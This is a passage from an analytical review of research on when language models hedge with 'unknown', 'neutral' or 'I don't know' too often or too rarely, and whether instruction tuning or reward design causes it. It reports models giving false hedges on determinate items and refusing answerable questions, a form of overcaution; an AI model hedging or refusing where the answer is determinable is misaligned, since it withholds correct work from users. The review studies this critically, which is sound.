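| ANLI: Llama 2, three instructions | 33.3% | 66.8% to 80.8% | unknown | at least 50% to 71% |
| Mathematics: Llama 2 | 33.3% | 37.6% | 63.4% | 24.7% |
| Mathematics: DeepSeek 67B | 33.3% | 38.7% | 78.5% | 18.8% |
| Mathematics: Llama 3 | 33.3% | 17.6% | 48.4% | 2.2% |
| Mathematics: Llama 3.1 70B | 33.3% | 29.4% | 72.0% | 8.1% |
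| Finance, first set: Llama 3.1 70B | 23.8% | 17.1% | 48.2% | 7.3% |
| Finance, second set: Llama 3.1 70B | 40.5% | 26.9% | 53.9% | 8.6% |

The two models that chose "neutral" too often on the mathematical pairs, Llama 2 and DeepSeek, did so because determinate pairs outnumbered neutral ones by two to one. Neither had a particular bias towards "neutral", since Llama 2's criterion was about +0.2 and DeepSeek's was close to zero. On ANLI, however, Llama 2's false-hedge rate was so high that it very probably did have such a bias.

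Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 had almost the same sensitivity on the mathematical pairs, about 2.0, but Llama 3's criterion was about 1.0 and Llama 3.1's was about 0.4. Llama 3 therefore required much more evidence to answer "neutral". It labeled 35% of the neutral pairs contradictions and 16% entailments. Llama 3 made only four false hedges, so its sensitivity is an especially rough estimate.

In many of the missed neutral pairs, the label depends on a qualification. One premise says that a mathematical object is known to have a property "in the nilpotent case", and the second sentence says that the object isn't known to have it. Several models overlooked the restriction and answered "contradiction". Another premise says that *magnetic* monopoles form a structure, and the second sentence says the same of monopoles in general. None of the first five models tested agreed with the human label, "neutral".

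Some labels are debatable, though. The mathematicians thought that working through "numerous examples" entails working through two, and the models didn't. De Paiva and colleagues also classified replies by looking for keywords in the first sentence and counted any reply that fitted no label as "neutral". This could have inflated the "neutral" count for models that didn't state their answer clearly in the first sentence, perhaps including Llama 2. Because the rule tends to raise the "neutral" count, the shortage of "neutral" answers from the other eight models is more convincing.

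### Fact-checking

Early ChatGPT often declined to judge true news. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 40 political headlines, half of them true.

| Headlines | Judged true | Judged false | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false | 0 | 18 | 2 |

The model was unsure about 65% of the true headlines and 10% of the false ones. With only 20 true headlines, the 95% interval for the first figure is about 43% to 82%, but the difference between the two rates is too large to be due to chance.

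All 40 headlines had a definite label, so every "unsure" counts as a false hedge, but many of these answers accurately reflected a lack of information. ChatGPT answered from memory, and its replies often said that an event was possible but that it had no information on whether the event had happened. A real event can be missing from a model's training data. Requiring ChatGPT to answer "true" or "false" didn't improve overall accuracy, so there is little sign that it had answered "unsure" where it could have given the correct label.

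DeVerna and colleagues tested these verdicts in an experiment with 2,159 Americans. People who saw that ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline were 9 points more likely to believe the headline than people who saw no fact-check. ChatGPT was unsure about only two false headlines, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but readers evidently didn't treat "unsure" as a reason to withhold belief.

More recent models make the opposite error when they have evidence to read. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), Xu tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4 on claims from the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC, giving them the evidence that its annotators had collected. The models could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. On 150 claims with the gold label "conflicting", they answered "supports" or "refutes" 21% to 48% of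 the time, depending on the model.

"Conflicting" means that some evidence supports the claim and some refutes it, whereas the usual uncertainty option, such as "unknown" in a logic test, means that the premises don't settle the question. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about long use of N95 masks by people with lung disease. A panel of three older models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 96%. Many readers would accept that answer, and the original annotators didn't report their agreement on the "conflicting" label separately.

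The "insufficient" label is closer to "unknown" than "conflicting" is, and the models also gave definite verdicts on claims with that label. On a second dataset, which Xu made by combining sources that support and refute a claim, three of the four models gave an unsupported definite verdict more often when the label was "insufficient" than when it was "conflicting". On AVeriTeC, all four did so less often when the label was "insufficient", but only 35 claims had that label. GPT-5.6 Terra gave a definite verdict on 3 of those 35 and on 29% of the conflicting claims.

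These rates came from a prompt that strongly favoured "conflicting". It listed four situations that call for the label, told the model not to give a definite verdict in mixed cases, and included three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". With a plain prompt that only named the four labels, the models gave definite verdicts on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. Xu says in one place that the detailed prompt led to more false "conflicting" verdicts on one-sided evidence than the plain prompt, and in another that it led to fewer, so it is unclear whether the instructions only made the models use the label more often or also improved their judgement.

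Models that wrongly give a definite verdict can often still identify conflicting evidence when asked about it directly. Xu asked each model, in a new conversation, whether the evidence was materially two-sided. The two models whose answers passed checks set in advance answered yes for about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly given a definite verdict, but for fewer than 12% of the claims they had judged correctly.

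The same model could hedge too much on claims with definite labels and too little on claims without them, so ChatGPT's "unsure" verdicts and these missed conflicts don't establish that fact-checking models have gone from one problem to the other. DeVerna and colleagues used only claims with definite labels, so they couldn't test whether ChatGPT hedges too little. Xu's main figures come only from claims without a definite label, where hedging was never a mistake.

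### Missing information

Questions that omit a necessary fact usually come without an uncertainty option, so a model has to say without being prompted that it can't answer, and models often don't. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that several reasoning models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of under-specified questions, although they answered most of the solvable ones correctly. The paper calls these frontier models, but the lowest figure is the same as the one it gives for a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate a larger one.

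A model with a high miss rate may not notice that information is missing, or it may notice and answer anyway. Gu and colleagues separated the two cases by having another model judge whether the written reasoning mentioned the missing information. They did this for two open models after reinforcement learning on questions with missing premises.

| Model after training | Noticed the gap | Abstained |
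|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 77.8% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64.7% | 52.7% |

If the models abstain only when they notice the gap, each still answered about 18% of the time when it noticed. If they sometimes abstain without mentioning the gap, the true proportion is higher. In the remaining misses, 22% of all questions for Qwen and 35% for DeepSeek, the model didn't notice the gap. A model may write that a fact is missing, assume a value for it, and then answer confidently, which resembles what Xu found with conflicting evidence.

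On FLD, models declared that the information was insufficient although the premises contained everything they needed. On mathematical problems with a missing number, models can make the opposite error and calculate an answer anyway. Differences in caution between the tasks don't fully explain this, because a model can answer "unknown" on a logic item after an incomplete search for a proof, and can start calculating on a mathematical problem after an incomplete check of the premises. In each case the model may be falling back on the kind of answer that the prompt makes easiest to give.

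### What the differences have in common

The evidence is strongest for the influence of the prompt, because several comparisons changed the prompt but kept the model and questions the same. Adding safety principles made a model that seldom answered "unknown" on BBQ do so on most questions. Xu's detailed instructions reduced unsupported definite verdicts in all four models. GPT-4o abstained on more than half of a set of answerable factual questions when the prompt offered an option to abstain and advised caution. Models abstained too rarely on questions that listed no such option, such as those with missing information, which fits the same pattern. But those questions also differ from BBQ and AVeriTeC in subject and format, so a fair test would compare the same questions with and without an explicit option to abstain.

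Models can choose the uncertain answer too often or too rarely even when the prompt contains all the evidence they need. The model that Bell and colleagues tested chose "unknown" on half of the disambiguated questions when the safety principles were present, and on almost none when they were absent. Xu's models also had complete evidence, but they gave definite answers too readily. Without evidence in the prompt, ChatGPT 3.5 hedged on most of the true headlines. However, models with about the same accuracy on questions about French regions chose "I don't know" at very different rates, so the amount of hedging also varies when models rely on memory.

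The effect of the label is harder to isolate because its wording varies with the task. "Neutral" appears mostly with sentence pairs, "unknown" with logic and stereotypes, and "insufficient" with fact-checking. On logic items, Ling and colleagues changed only the label, from "Unknown" to "Indeterminate" or "I don't know", and found no significant difference. None of these comparisons rules out a different effect for "neutral", which a model may treat as a description of tone or as a moderate position.

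The mathematical pairs provide the fairest comparison of Llama generations, since the models received the same pairs and the same prompt. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the false-hedge rate fell from 25% to 2% and the hit rate fell from 63% to 48%. Both rates then rose part of the way back with Llama 3.1, so the models did not shift steadily from hedging to guessing. Age may not explain the differences, since the models also differed in other ways and the treatment of unreadable replies may have affected Llama 2 most.

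Other results don't fit that timeline. The question-answering models of 2021 guessed too often on BBQ, two years before Llama 2 chose "neutral" too often on ANLI. In 2026, Ling and colleagues found frequent false hedges on logic items in GPT-5.4-nano, while Xu found missed conflicts in GPT-5.6 Terra. The two models come from the same company and year but differ in size, and no one has published both error rates for either model on both tasks.

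## Is instruction tuning the cause?

Comparing finished models can't reveal where a hedging habit comes from, because GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.6 Terra may differ in every stage of their training. The natural test is to compare one model before and after instruction tuning. Ling and colleagues do this with open models and conclude that instruction tuning induces the bias. Their conclusion depends on three premises:

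1. Tuned models choose "Unknown" on determinate items more often than their base versions do.
2. The difference isn't a by-product of something else that tuning changes, such as reasoning ability or skill at following a test's format.
3. The difference arises in supervised tuning, and not in preference training or reinforcement learning.

The evidence supports the first premise for small models in one family. It is much weaker for the other two.

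### Base and tuned versions of Gemma 4

Ling and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4 models at four sizes (E2B, E4B, 26B-A4B and 31B) on items from FLD and FOLIO. All the items were determinate, so every "Unknown" was a false hedge.

At the two small sizes, the tuned versions hedged much more often than the base versions and were also more accurate. At the two large sizes, they were still more accurate but hedged about as often as the base versions. Pooled over the eight combinations of size and dataset, the difference in hedging was statistically significant (p < 0.01).

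Ling and colleagues infer that instruction tuning creates the bias and that larger size mitigates it. But as the models got larger, the tuned versions hedged less and the base versions hedged more, and their explanation doesn't account for the increase in the base versions. The large base models hedged about as often as their tuned versions, so a large model can develop the bias without instruction tuning.

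One possible explanation is that a large base model has already learned from ordinary text how to take a test with three possible answers, while a small one learns this only from tuning. The small base models might then have a low false-hedge rate because they barely do the task. The test on French regions offers slight evidence for this. The base version of Gemma-4-E2B rarely chose "I don't know" there, but it was probably choosing answers largely by their letter rather than their content.

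### The "tax ratio"

Ling and colleagues express the cost of tuning as a ratio:

> tax ratio = rise in false-hedge rate from base to tuned / rise in accuracy from base to tuned

For the two small models on FLD, the ratio was between 0.8 and 1.5, so each 10-point gain in accuracy came with 8 to 15 more points of false hedging. For the two large models, the ratio was close to zero.

They add that at a ratio of about 1, the false hedges roughly cancel the gain in accuracy. That is wrong if they measured accuracy with "Unknown" available, because an "Unknown" on a determinate item already counts as an error. The gain is what remains after deducting the hedges. An invented example with a ratio of exactly 1 shows this:

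| Version | Correct | "Unknown" | Wrong or unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 40% | 5% | 55% |
| Tuned | 50% | 15% | 35% |

Users of the tuned model get more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones. In general, wrong and unreadable answers fall by the gain in accuracy times (one plus the tax ratio). If the accuracies instead come from the test without "Unknown", the ratio combines results from two different tests, so it doesn't show whether users gain or lose correct answers on the three-option test.

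The example also bears on whether the extra hedging is a by-product of capability. Ling and colleagues argue that ignorance can't explain the hedging, since accuracy rose at the same time. But the tuned model in the table may solve more items than the base model and guess less on the rest. Measuring its accuracy on the items where it hedged, with the "Unknown" option removed, would help separate the two explanations. Ling and colleagues ran the Gemma models with and without the option, so their data should allow this check.

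The comparison has no undetermined items either, so we can't tell whether tuning made the small models more likely to choose "cannot be determined" in general or worse at telling undetermined items from determined ones.

### Is a base model trying to answer?

*Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) raises the more basic objection that a base model's output may not be an attempt to answer the question. The most likely continuation of a question is not always the correct answer. For example, some textbooks print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake, so a base model that has learned this pattern might continue a question with option C and an explanation of why C is incorrect. Instruction tuning changes this because, in its training examples, a successful response always follows the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

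A small base model may rarely write "Unknown" because exam questions in its training text rarely have that answer. Its low false-hedge rate would then be a poor measure of how readily it hedges. Ling and colleagues also prompted the models differently, giving the base models plain text ending in "Reasoning:" and the tuned models the same question in chat format. That was a sensible way to get usable output from both, but it means that the two groups differed in prompt format as well as training.

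Earlier research on other biases had the same difficulty. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) measured the certainty effect, people's tendency to prefer a sure prize to a risky one that is worth more on average. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (maximum bias), the original GPT-3 scored 0.00, an instruction-tuned version scored 0.24, and a version also trained on human feedback scored 0.67. But the team scored the tuned models by what they wrote, and the pretrained models by the probability they gave to each candidate answer, because in early trials the pretrained models tended to produce more questions instead of answers. Some of the increase could come from this difference in scoring.

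The difference in ability between base and tuned models depends on how it is measured. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared the base and tuned versions of eight models, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was correct. On school mathematics problems without worked examples, the base version of Llama3-70B beat the tuned version by 32.7 points. With eight worked examples in the prompt, its lead was about 4 points. On another mathematics set, changing the grading program reduced the lead of Qwen3-14B's base version from 10.8 points to 0.8. Munjal and colleagues also used a different sampling method for the base models, and they say their results don't support causal claims about instruction tuning. Because the measured difference varies so much, we can't subtract the effect of ability and treat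 the remainder as a bias.

A fairer comparison would give both versions the same worked examples, with "true", "false" and "unknown" equally common among the answers. It would also report how many replies from each version were readable.

### Tracing the effect to a stage of training

To find out which kind of training matters, Ling and colleagues examined the internals of three versions of Olmo-3-7B: the base model, one with supervised tuning, and one made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

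They used a technique called the *logit lens*. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. After the last layer, a final step converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens applies this step to the lists from earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of what the model would output if it stopped there.

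One prompt asked the models to answer PROVED or DISPROVED in a single word. Another added UNKNOWN and told them to choose it if the facts couldn't determine the conclusion. At the position just before the answer, the team computed

> log P(UNKNOWN) − log[P(PROVED) + P(DISPROVED)]

for each of 33 layers. This is the logarithm of the odds of UNKNOWN against a definite verdict. They then measured how far it rose when the prompt offered UNKNOWN. The last column of the table converts the rise at the last layer into odds, assuming natural logarithms.

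| Version of Olmo-3-7B | Average rise, layers 26 to 33 | Rise at the last layer | Odds of UNKNOWN multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 13.9 | 11.7 | about 120,000 |
| Base | 4.7 | 5.4 | about 220 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.63 | 0.6 | about 1.8 |

The rise was sharp only in the last eight layers. Ling and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from supervised tuning and that the later layers override an answer the model had already reached.

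#### Why a large rise may not mean more hedging

The size of the rise depends on the starting odds. The prompt without UNKNOWN permits only two words, so a model that follows instructions well should give UNKNOWN almost no probability. Suppose the supervised version starts with odds of 1 to 1,000,000 and the base model with odds of 1 to 1,000. Multiplying by the factors in the table brings the supervised version to about 1 to 8 and the base model to about 1 to 4.5. The supervised version's odds would rise far more, but it would still be less likely to choose UNKNOWN. Better instruction-following could therefore produce this pattern without any bias, and the odds when UNKNOWN is available would be more informative than the change.

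The experiment also generated no answers, so it gives no false-hedge rate for any of the three versions. The one-word format did not allow reasoning, whereas the models in the main tests reasoned before answering. The formula also leaves out the option mass, which could be tiny in a version that would normally start its reply with another word.

The formula compares UNKNOWN with the two definite verdicts combined, so it doesn't show whether the model favoured the correct verdict at any layer and then overrode it. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that they only infer this override, and suggest testing for it directly. A middle layer can also hold information in a form that the final step can't decode, so the model may already have begun to favour UNKNOWN at a layer where little change appears.

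The internal signal barely distinguished false hedges from ordinary mistakes. In the supervised version, the signal's average on false hedges differed by only 1.0 from its average on items the model got wrong even without the "cannot be determined" option.

#### Differences between the checkpoints

According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the supervised version started from a model already tuned on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two reasoning models. It then trained on about 2.2 million more examples, with the reasoning removed. Ling and colleagues describe it as the base model plus supervised tuning, which omits the intermediate model. The version with only reinforcement learning used roughly 105,000 prompts.

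Both earlier rounds were supervised, so supervised tuning could still be responsible. But the comparison can't separate the effect of instruction examples from that of imitating reasoning models, or the effect of the kind of training from that of the amount.

The base model is also a puzzling reference point, because the reinforcement-learning version was trained from it yet had a much smaller rise. Either that training or the prompt format reduced the response to the added option. The base model received plain text, while the other two models received the chat format.

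The comparison leaves out preference training, although there is evidence that it affects abstention. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports that the preference-trained checkpoint of Olmo 3 Instruct 7B refused more often than the supervised one when writing about facts. On multiple-choice questions, Moon found that overconfidence rose from supervised tuning to preference training in all four training recipes tested, by 9.3 points on average, while accuracy hardly changed. Neither result concerns "unknown" answers to logic questions, but they make it hard to assume that only the supervised stage matters.

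A single series of checkpoints can't fully settle the question either, because each stage inherits the effects of earlier stages. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) deals with this by training models along five paths. One path stops after supervised tuning, and the other four add preference training, reinforcement learning, or both in either order. The same design would work for hedging.

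### Evidence that tuning makes models abstain less

#### Questions with no correct option

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, asked models to add two numbers, gave them two wrong sums as options, and told them to respond only with A or B. A model scored a point if it said that neither option was right or gave the correct sum. The base versions usually did much better than the instruction-tuned ones when the prompt gave no further hints.

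| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 99% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80% | 39% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 92% | 12% after instruction tuning, 100% after further reinforcement learning |

The tuned models could do the arithmetic. When one of the two options was correct, every tuned model in the table chose it at least 86% of the time. Góral and colleagues conclude that tuning can make a model less likely to question its instructions.

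But a base model could score well just by ignoring the instruction. Qwen2-Math-7B's base version scored 99% with no hint and 95.5% when the prompt required exactly one of the two options, so the requirement made little difference. In a published example from a related test, this model calculates that 59 + 63 is 122 and writes that the correct answer isn't among the options. It then generates more quiz questions and starts answering them, so it is also continuing a worksheet, as Chan and colleagues would expect.

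#### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were made from. A language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 66% of the questions that called for abstention, while its DeepSeek-R1 version abstained on 46%. Qwen 2.5 32B abstained on 71%, while s1.1, a reasoning model made from it, abstained on 43%. The average drop of 24% that they report is in percentage points. Relative to the original rates, the drops are 30% and 39%.

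Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. The models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a series of models made from Llama 3.1 with public checkpoints after each stage. These are the averages over the whole benchmark:

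| Checkpoint | Hit rate, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Hit rate, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| After supervised tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| After preference training | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| After reinforcement learning | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

Preference training raised the hit rate by 10 points at both sizes. Supervised tuning left it almost unchanged in the small model and raised it by 8 points in the large one. On questions with missing context, which most resemble undetermined logic items, supervised tuning sharply reduced the hit rate in the small model. Some of the overall improvement may come from familiarity with the benchmark, because Tülu's training data includes examples from CoCoNot, one of the benchmark's sources.

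#### Confidence on causal questions

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) also reports that instruction tuning makes models overconfident. Its cleanest comparison is between the Pythia base models and Dolly, a set of instruction-tuned versions of them. The Pythia models were well calibrated, but the 7-billion-parameter version was right on only 25.1% of four-option questions, which is about chance, so it could be well calibrated just by spreading its probability evenly. The most overconfident model was a *base* version of Qwen, which was more than 95% confident but right only 32.8% of the time. The paper nevertheless counts Qwen among its instruction-tuned models when it draws its conclusion. It is therefore weak evidence against Ling and colleagues.

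### Stage of training or an explicit option?

Ling and colleagues see no conflict between their result and AbstentionBench's because they think tuning can make a model answer questions it should abstain on and also abstain on questions it should answer. This is possible, since the two results concern different errors (misses and false hedges), but it doesn't explain why tuning would cause both.

The behavior that training examples and rewards encourage probably matters more than whether a stage uses supervised tuning or reinforcement learning. Olmo's small rise after reinforcement learning and the drop of 1 or 2 points in the last stage of Tülu 3 fit the idea that supervised tuning increases abstention and reinforcement learning reduces it. The larger effects don't fit. Both reasoning models behind the 24-point drop learned to reason through supervised training on solutions written by other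 models. In DeepSeekMath, instruction tuning nearly eliminated the rejection of wrong options, and reinforcement learning restored it completely.

An explicit option to abstain is a better explanation. Góral and colleagues offered no way to abstain. In AbstentionBench, 23 of the 30 question sets are open-ended, so the model usually has to point out the problem unprompted. Ling and colleagues, by contrast, named a third verdict in the instruction and listed it among the answers.

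Some tuned models scored much higher when told they could reject the options. When Góral and colleagues added that the answer might not be among the options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 0.1% to 99%, though GPT-4o's rose only from 0% to 0.9%. Kirichenko and colleagues also increased abstention with a system prompt that described when to abstain.

False hedges also seem to be rare when there is no such option. On most of AbstentionBench's datasets, nearly all of the models' abstentions were appropriate. If 95% of a model's abstentions were appropriate, its hit rate were 66%, and the two kinds of question were equally common, its false-hedge rate would be about 3.5%. In the tests by Ling and colleagues, the false-hedge rate averaged 34.5%. The models and questions were different, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the option.

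Tuned models may treat the listed answers as the only ones allowed. When Góral and colleagues replaced the wrong sums with random nouns, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose a noun every time. This restriction would explain why tuned models abstain too little when the list has no suitable answer, and it would still let them abstain when "Unknown" is listed. It can't explain why they choose "Unknown" when the correct answer is also listed, so false hedges need another cause, such as an incomplete search for a proof or a habit learned from training examples.

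None of these experiments measured both error rates, with and without an explicit option, at every stage of one model's training. Doing so would show when the false hedges appear and whether they depend on the option. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which studies 32 other biases, uses a design that could separate the effects of tuning from those of pretraining. It trains separate copies of two base models on each of two instruction datasets, giving four tuned models. If the false-hedge rate depended mainly on the dataset, that would be strong evidence that instruction tuning is the cause. If it depended mainly on the base model, the tendency would have begun in pretraining.

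## How training examples and rewards can teach the habit

If further training makes a model hedge on determinate items, it must do so through the answers the model learns to imitate or the rewards it receives. The model can pick up the habit even if every label in the training data is correct.

### Learning the proportions of the labels

In supervised tuning, the loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the example's answer. Suppose a model can't tell the items in some group apart, so it gives all of them the same probabilities. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the group with label *i* and *q*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to that label, the average loss is

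> −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ + Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

The labels fix the first sum on the right, so training can reduce only the second. That sum has the same form as the CKLD and reaches its minimum of zero only when every *q*ᵢ equals *p*ᵢ, that is, when the model predicts the group's label proportions.

Suppose the correct answer is "cannot be determined" for 40% of a group of items, "true" for 30% and "false" for 30%. A model that samples its answers from these probabilities hedges 40% of the time. A model that always gives the most likely answer, as at temperature 0, hedges on every item, including the 60% that are determinate. It may have learned that such items are probably determinate, but "true" and "false" each have a probability of only 30%, so "cannot be determined" is still the most likely answer. If the shares were 30%, 35% and 35%, the same model would never hedge.

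A model usually has some evidence about each item, and the label proportions only shift its decision. The three commercial models that hedged on a third of determinate logic items had a pooled sensitivity of 1.44 and a criterion of −0.32. The formula for the best criterion implies that training to minimise sorting errors would produce that value if about 61% of the training items were undetermined. If the models also couldn't tell true items from false ones, about 44% would be enough, because "true" and "false" would split the probability on the definite answers equally and "unknown" would only need to exceed one half of it.

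Ling and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 made models hedge slightly more. This doesn't fit the simplest version of this account, in which "unknown" is just the most likely guess and a higher temperature should make models hedge less. The test isn't decisive, because the models reasoned in writing before answering, so the temperature also changed their reasoning.

### Changing the labels of unfamiliar examples

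The most direct evidence comes from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They call a question unfamiliar if the pretrained model does badly on it. They hypothesised that tuning teaches the model a "blind guess", the response that minimises the loss over all the unfamiliar training examples regardless of the question, and that the model falls back on this guess when a new question is unfamiliar. They tested this on Llama 2 7B by changing only the labels of the training examples.

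On MMLU, a question counted as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. One model was tuned on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. A second was tuned on a set where the answers to the familiar questions were spread evenly, but those to the unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% for B and 50% for C, whatever the correct answer was.

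TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions without answer options. Kang and colleagues counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model got more than 6 of 12 attempts wrong. They trained three models on different labels.

| Labels in training | What the model did as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | gave more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | said "I don't know" more often |
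| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen at random | said "I don't know" about as often as before |

The training data for the last two models had equally many "I don't know" labels, so the difference in where the models abstained came from which questions had those labels.

These results strongly support the label-proportion account for short answers from memory. It is less certain that the account applies to logic items. The premises of a logic item supply all the facts, so the counterpart of an unfamiliar question would be an item whose proof the model can't follow. Kang and colleagues didn't train on such items, and their models answered without writing out any reasoning. Kang and colleagues add that many real questions are partly familiar, and that their account doesn't describe those well.

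*SHAM-Bench* (2026) shows the same kind of carry-over in models tuned to flag unsupported statements in text. A detector trained on RAGTruth, where such statements are rare, flagged too few. Another, trained on PsiloQA, where 96% of the examples contain at least one, flagged too many on test sets where they are rare. These results confirm only that a tuned model can reproduce its training proportions on a test with other proportions, because the benchmark doesn't separate familiar examples from unfamiliar ones. *Does This Look Familiar to You?* (2025) reports that training on unfamiliar data made a model's predictions more spread out. The paper interprets this as better generalisation, but guessing blindly among several labels would also spread them out.

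### Uncertainty options in instruction datasets

Instruction datasets have included uncertainty options from the start. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "instruction tuning" for their model FLAN. They rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions, with ten templates for each dataset, and added a list of permitted answers to every classification task. In one template for ANLI, a paragraph is followed by the question "Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that" some statement is true, with the options "Yes", "It's impossible to say" and "No". In the paper's opening figure, the middle option is "it is not possible to tell". Some examples in the published training data omit the list of options but still have that phrase as the correct response.

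The same training mix also teaches the opposite convention. Another inference dataset, RTE, uses the same question wording but offers only "yes" and "no". One example pairs a paragraph about a Vatican document on sex-change procedures with the statement that such operations are becoming more common. The paragraph doesn't settle this, and the target answer is "no". A model trained on both datasets has to use the answer options to decide how to label an unproved statement. It may learn to choose an uncertainty option, whenever one is offered, for anything it has failed to prove. That would fit the evidence that false hedges depend on an explicit option, but it remains a guess because Wei and colleagues report FLAN's accuracy, not how often it chose each answer.

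They don't give the share of uncertain labels either. Their mixing rule caps the weight of each dataset at 3,000 examples. If each of ANLI's three rounds counts separately, and a third of the labels in ANLI, SNLI and the similar dataset MNLI are uncertain, then about 3% of all training examples have an uncertainty option as the answer. But when a model sees that option in the list, it will fall back on how often the option was the answer in training examples with such a list, which is about a third of the time. The mix also contains SQuAD v2, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage.

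With three possible answers, a one-third share favors none of them, so FLAN's labels wouldn't by themselves make a model hedge too much. They could if "cannot be determined" were a more common label among the examples the model found hard. This is plausible for sentence pairs, since SNLI's annotators agreed less about "neutral" than about the other two labels.

For most assistants, nobody outside the developer can check whether training examples or rewards taught the habit. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre and Roberts (2023) released a larger set of Google's instruction data and noted that much of the data behind instruction tuning remained unreleased.

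*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) reports that the developers of T0, an open model, left all inference tasks out of its training, while the training of Flan-T5, another open model, included them. Webson and colleagues gave both models two sentences with an instruction for a task other than inference, such as deciding whether the sentences had the same meaning. Both models tended to judge whether the first sentence entailed the second instead. T0 had this tendency without any inference examples in its training, so not every such habit should be attributed to matching training data. The experiment did not measure hedging, because the only answers were "yes" and "no". Giving both models the same three-option test would show whether Flan-T5 makes more false hedges.

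### One label for two reasons

Ling and colleagues propose a different cause, which they call a mismatch in instruction tuning. Training gives the same signal whether a model abstains because a problem has no answer or because the problem is too difficult, so a model that learns from both cases could come to treat difficulty as a sign that nothing follows from the premises.

This is a hypothesis. Ling and colleagues didn't look for such examples in any instruction data or train a model on them. Their other results, such as more hedging on items with longer proofs, fit the hypothesis, but an incomplete search for a proof would also explain them without any mismatched labels.

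Unlike the label-proportion account, the mismatch account requires some determinate items to have the wrong label. Suppose 40 of 100 hard items are undetermined. With correct labels, a model that can't tell the items apart learns to give "unknown" a probability of 40%. If the labels come from an older model that also answered "unknown" on 20 of the 60 determinate items, the probability rises to 60%. A stronger model trained on those responses may also learn to answer "unknown" on items it could have solved.

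### Rewards for answers and abstentions

Reinforcement learning rewards the model for its own answers. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *r* for an abstention. A policy that maximises its expected reward then abstains whenever its chance of being right is below *r*, by the earlier threshold formula. With *r* = 0 it never gains by abstaining, so training teaches the model to guess. On a true-or-false question, a blind guess is right half the time, so abstaining has a higher expected reward than guessing blindly only if *r* is above 0.5.

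That argument assumes that every question has a definite answer. If some items are undetermined, "cannot be determined" earns 1 on those items. In the earlier group with shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, suppose the 40% are undetermined and a wrong hedge earns nothing (*r* = 0). A policy that chooses "cannot be determined" with probability *h* then earns an average of 0.4*h* + 0.3(1 − *h*), or 0.3 + 0.1*h*, which is highest when *h* is 1. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model towards hedging on the whole group, even when its answers are sampled, whereas supervised tuning would stop at 40%.

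Some developers also penalise wrong answers. *TruthRL* (2025) compares a binary reward, which gives wrong answers and abstentions the same −1, with a ternary one that gives abstentions 0. *TIAR* (2026) points out that under the ternary reward, answering earns more than abstaining on average only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, however hard the questions are. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varies the reward for abstaining. Kang and colleagues tried two rewards on MMLU and TriviaQA.

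| Reward | Right | Abstain | Wrong | Abstaining pays if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TruthRL*, binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | never pays |
| *TruthRL*, ternary | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
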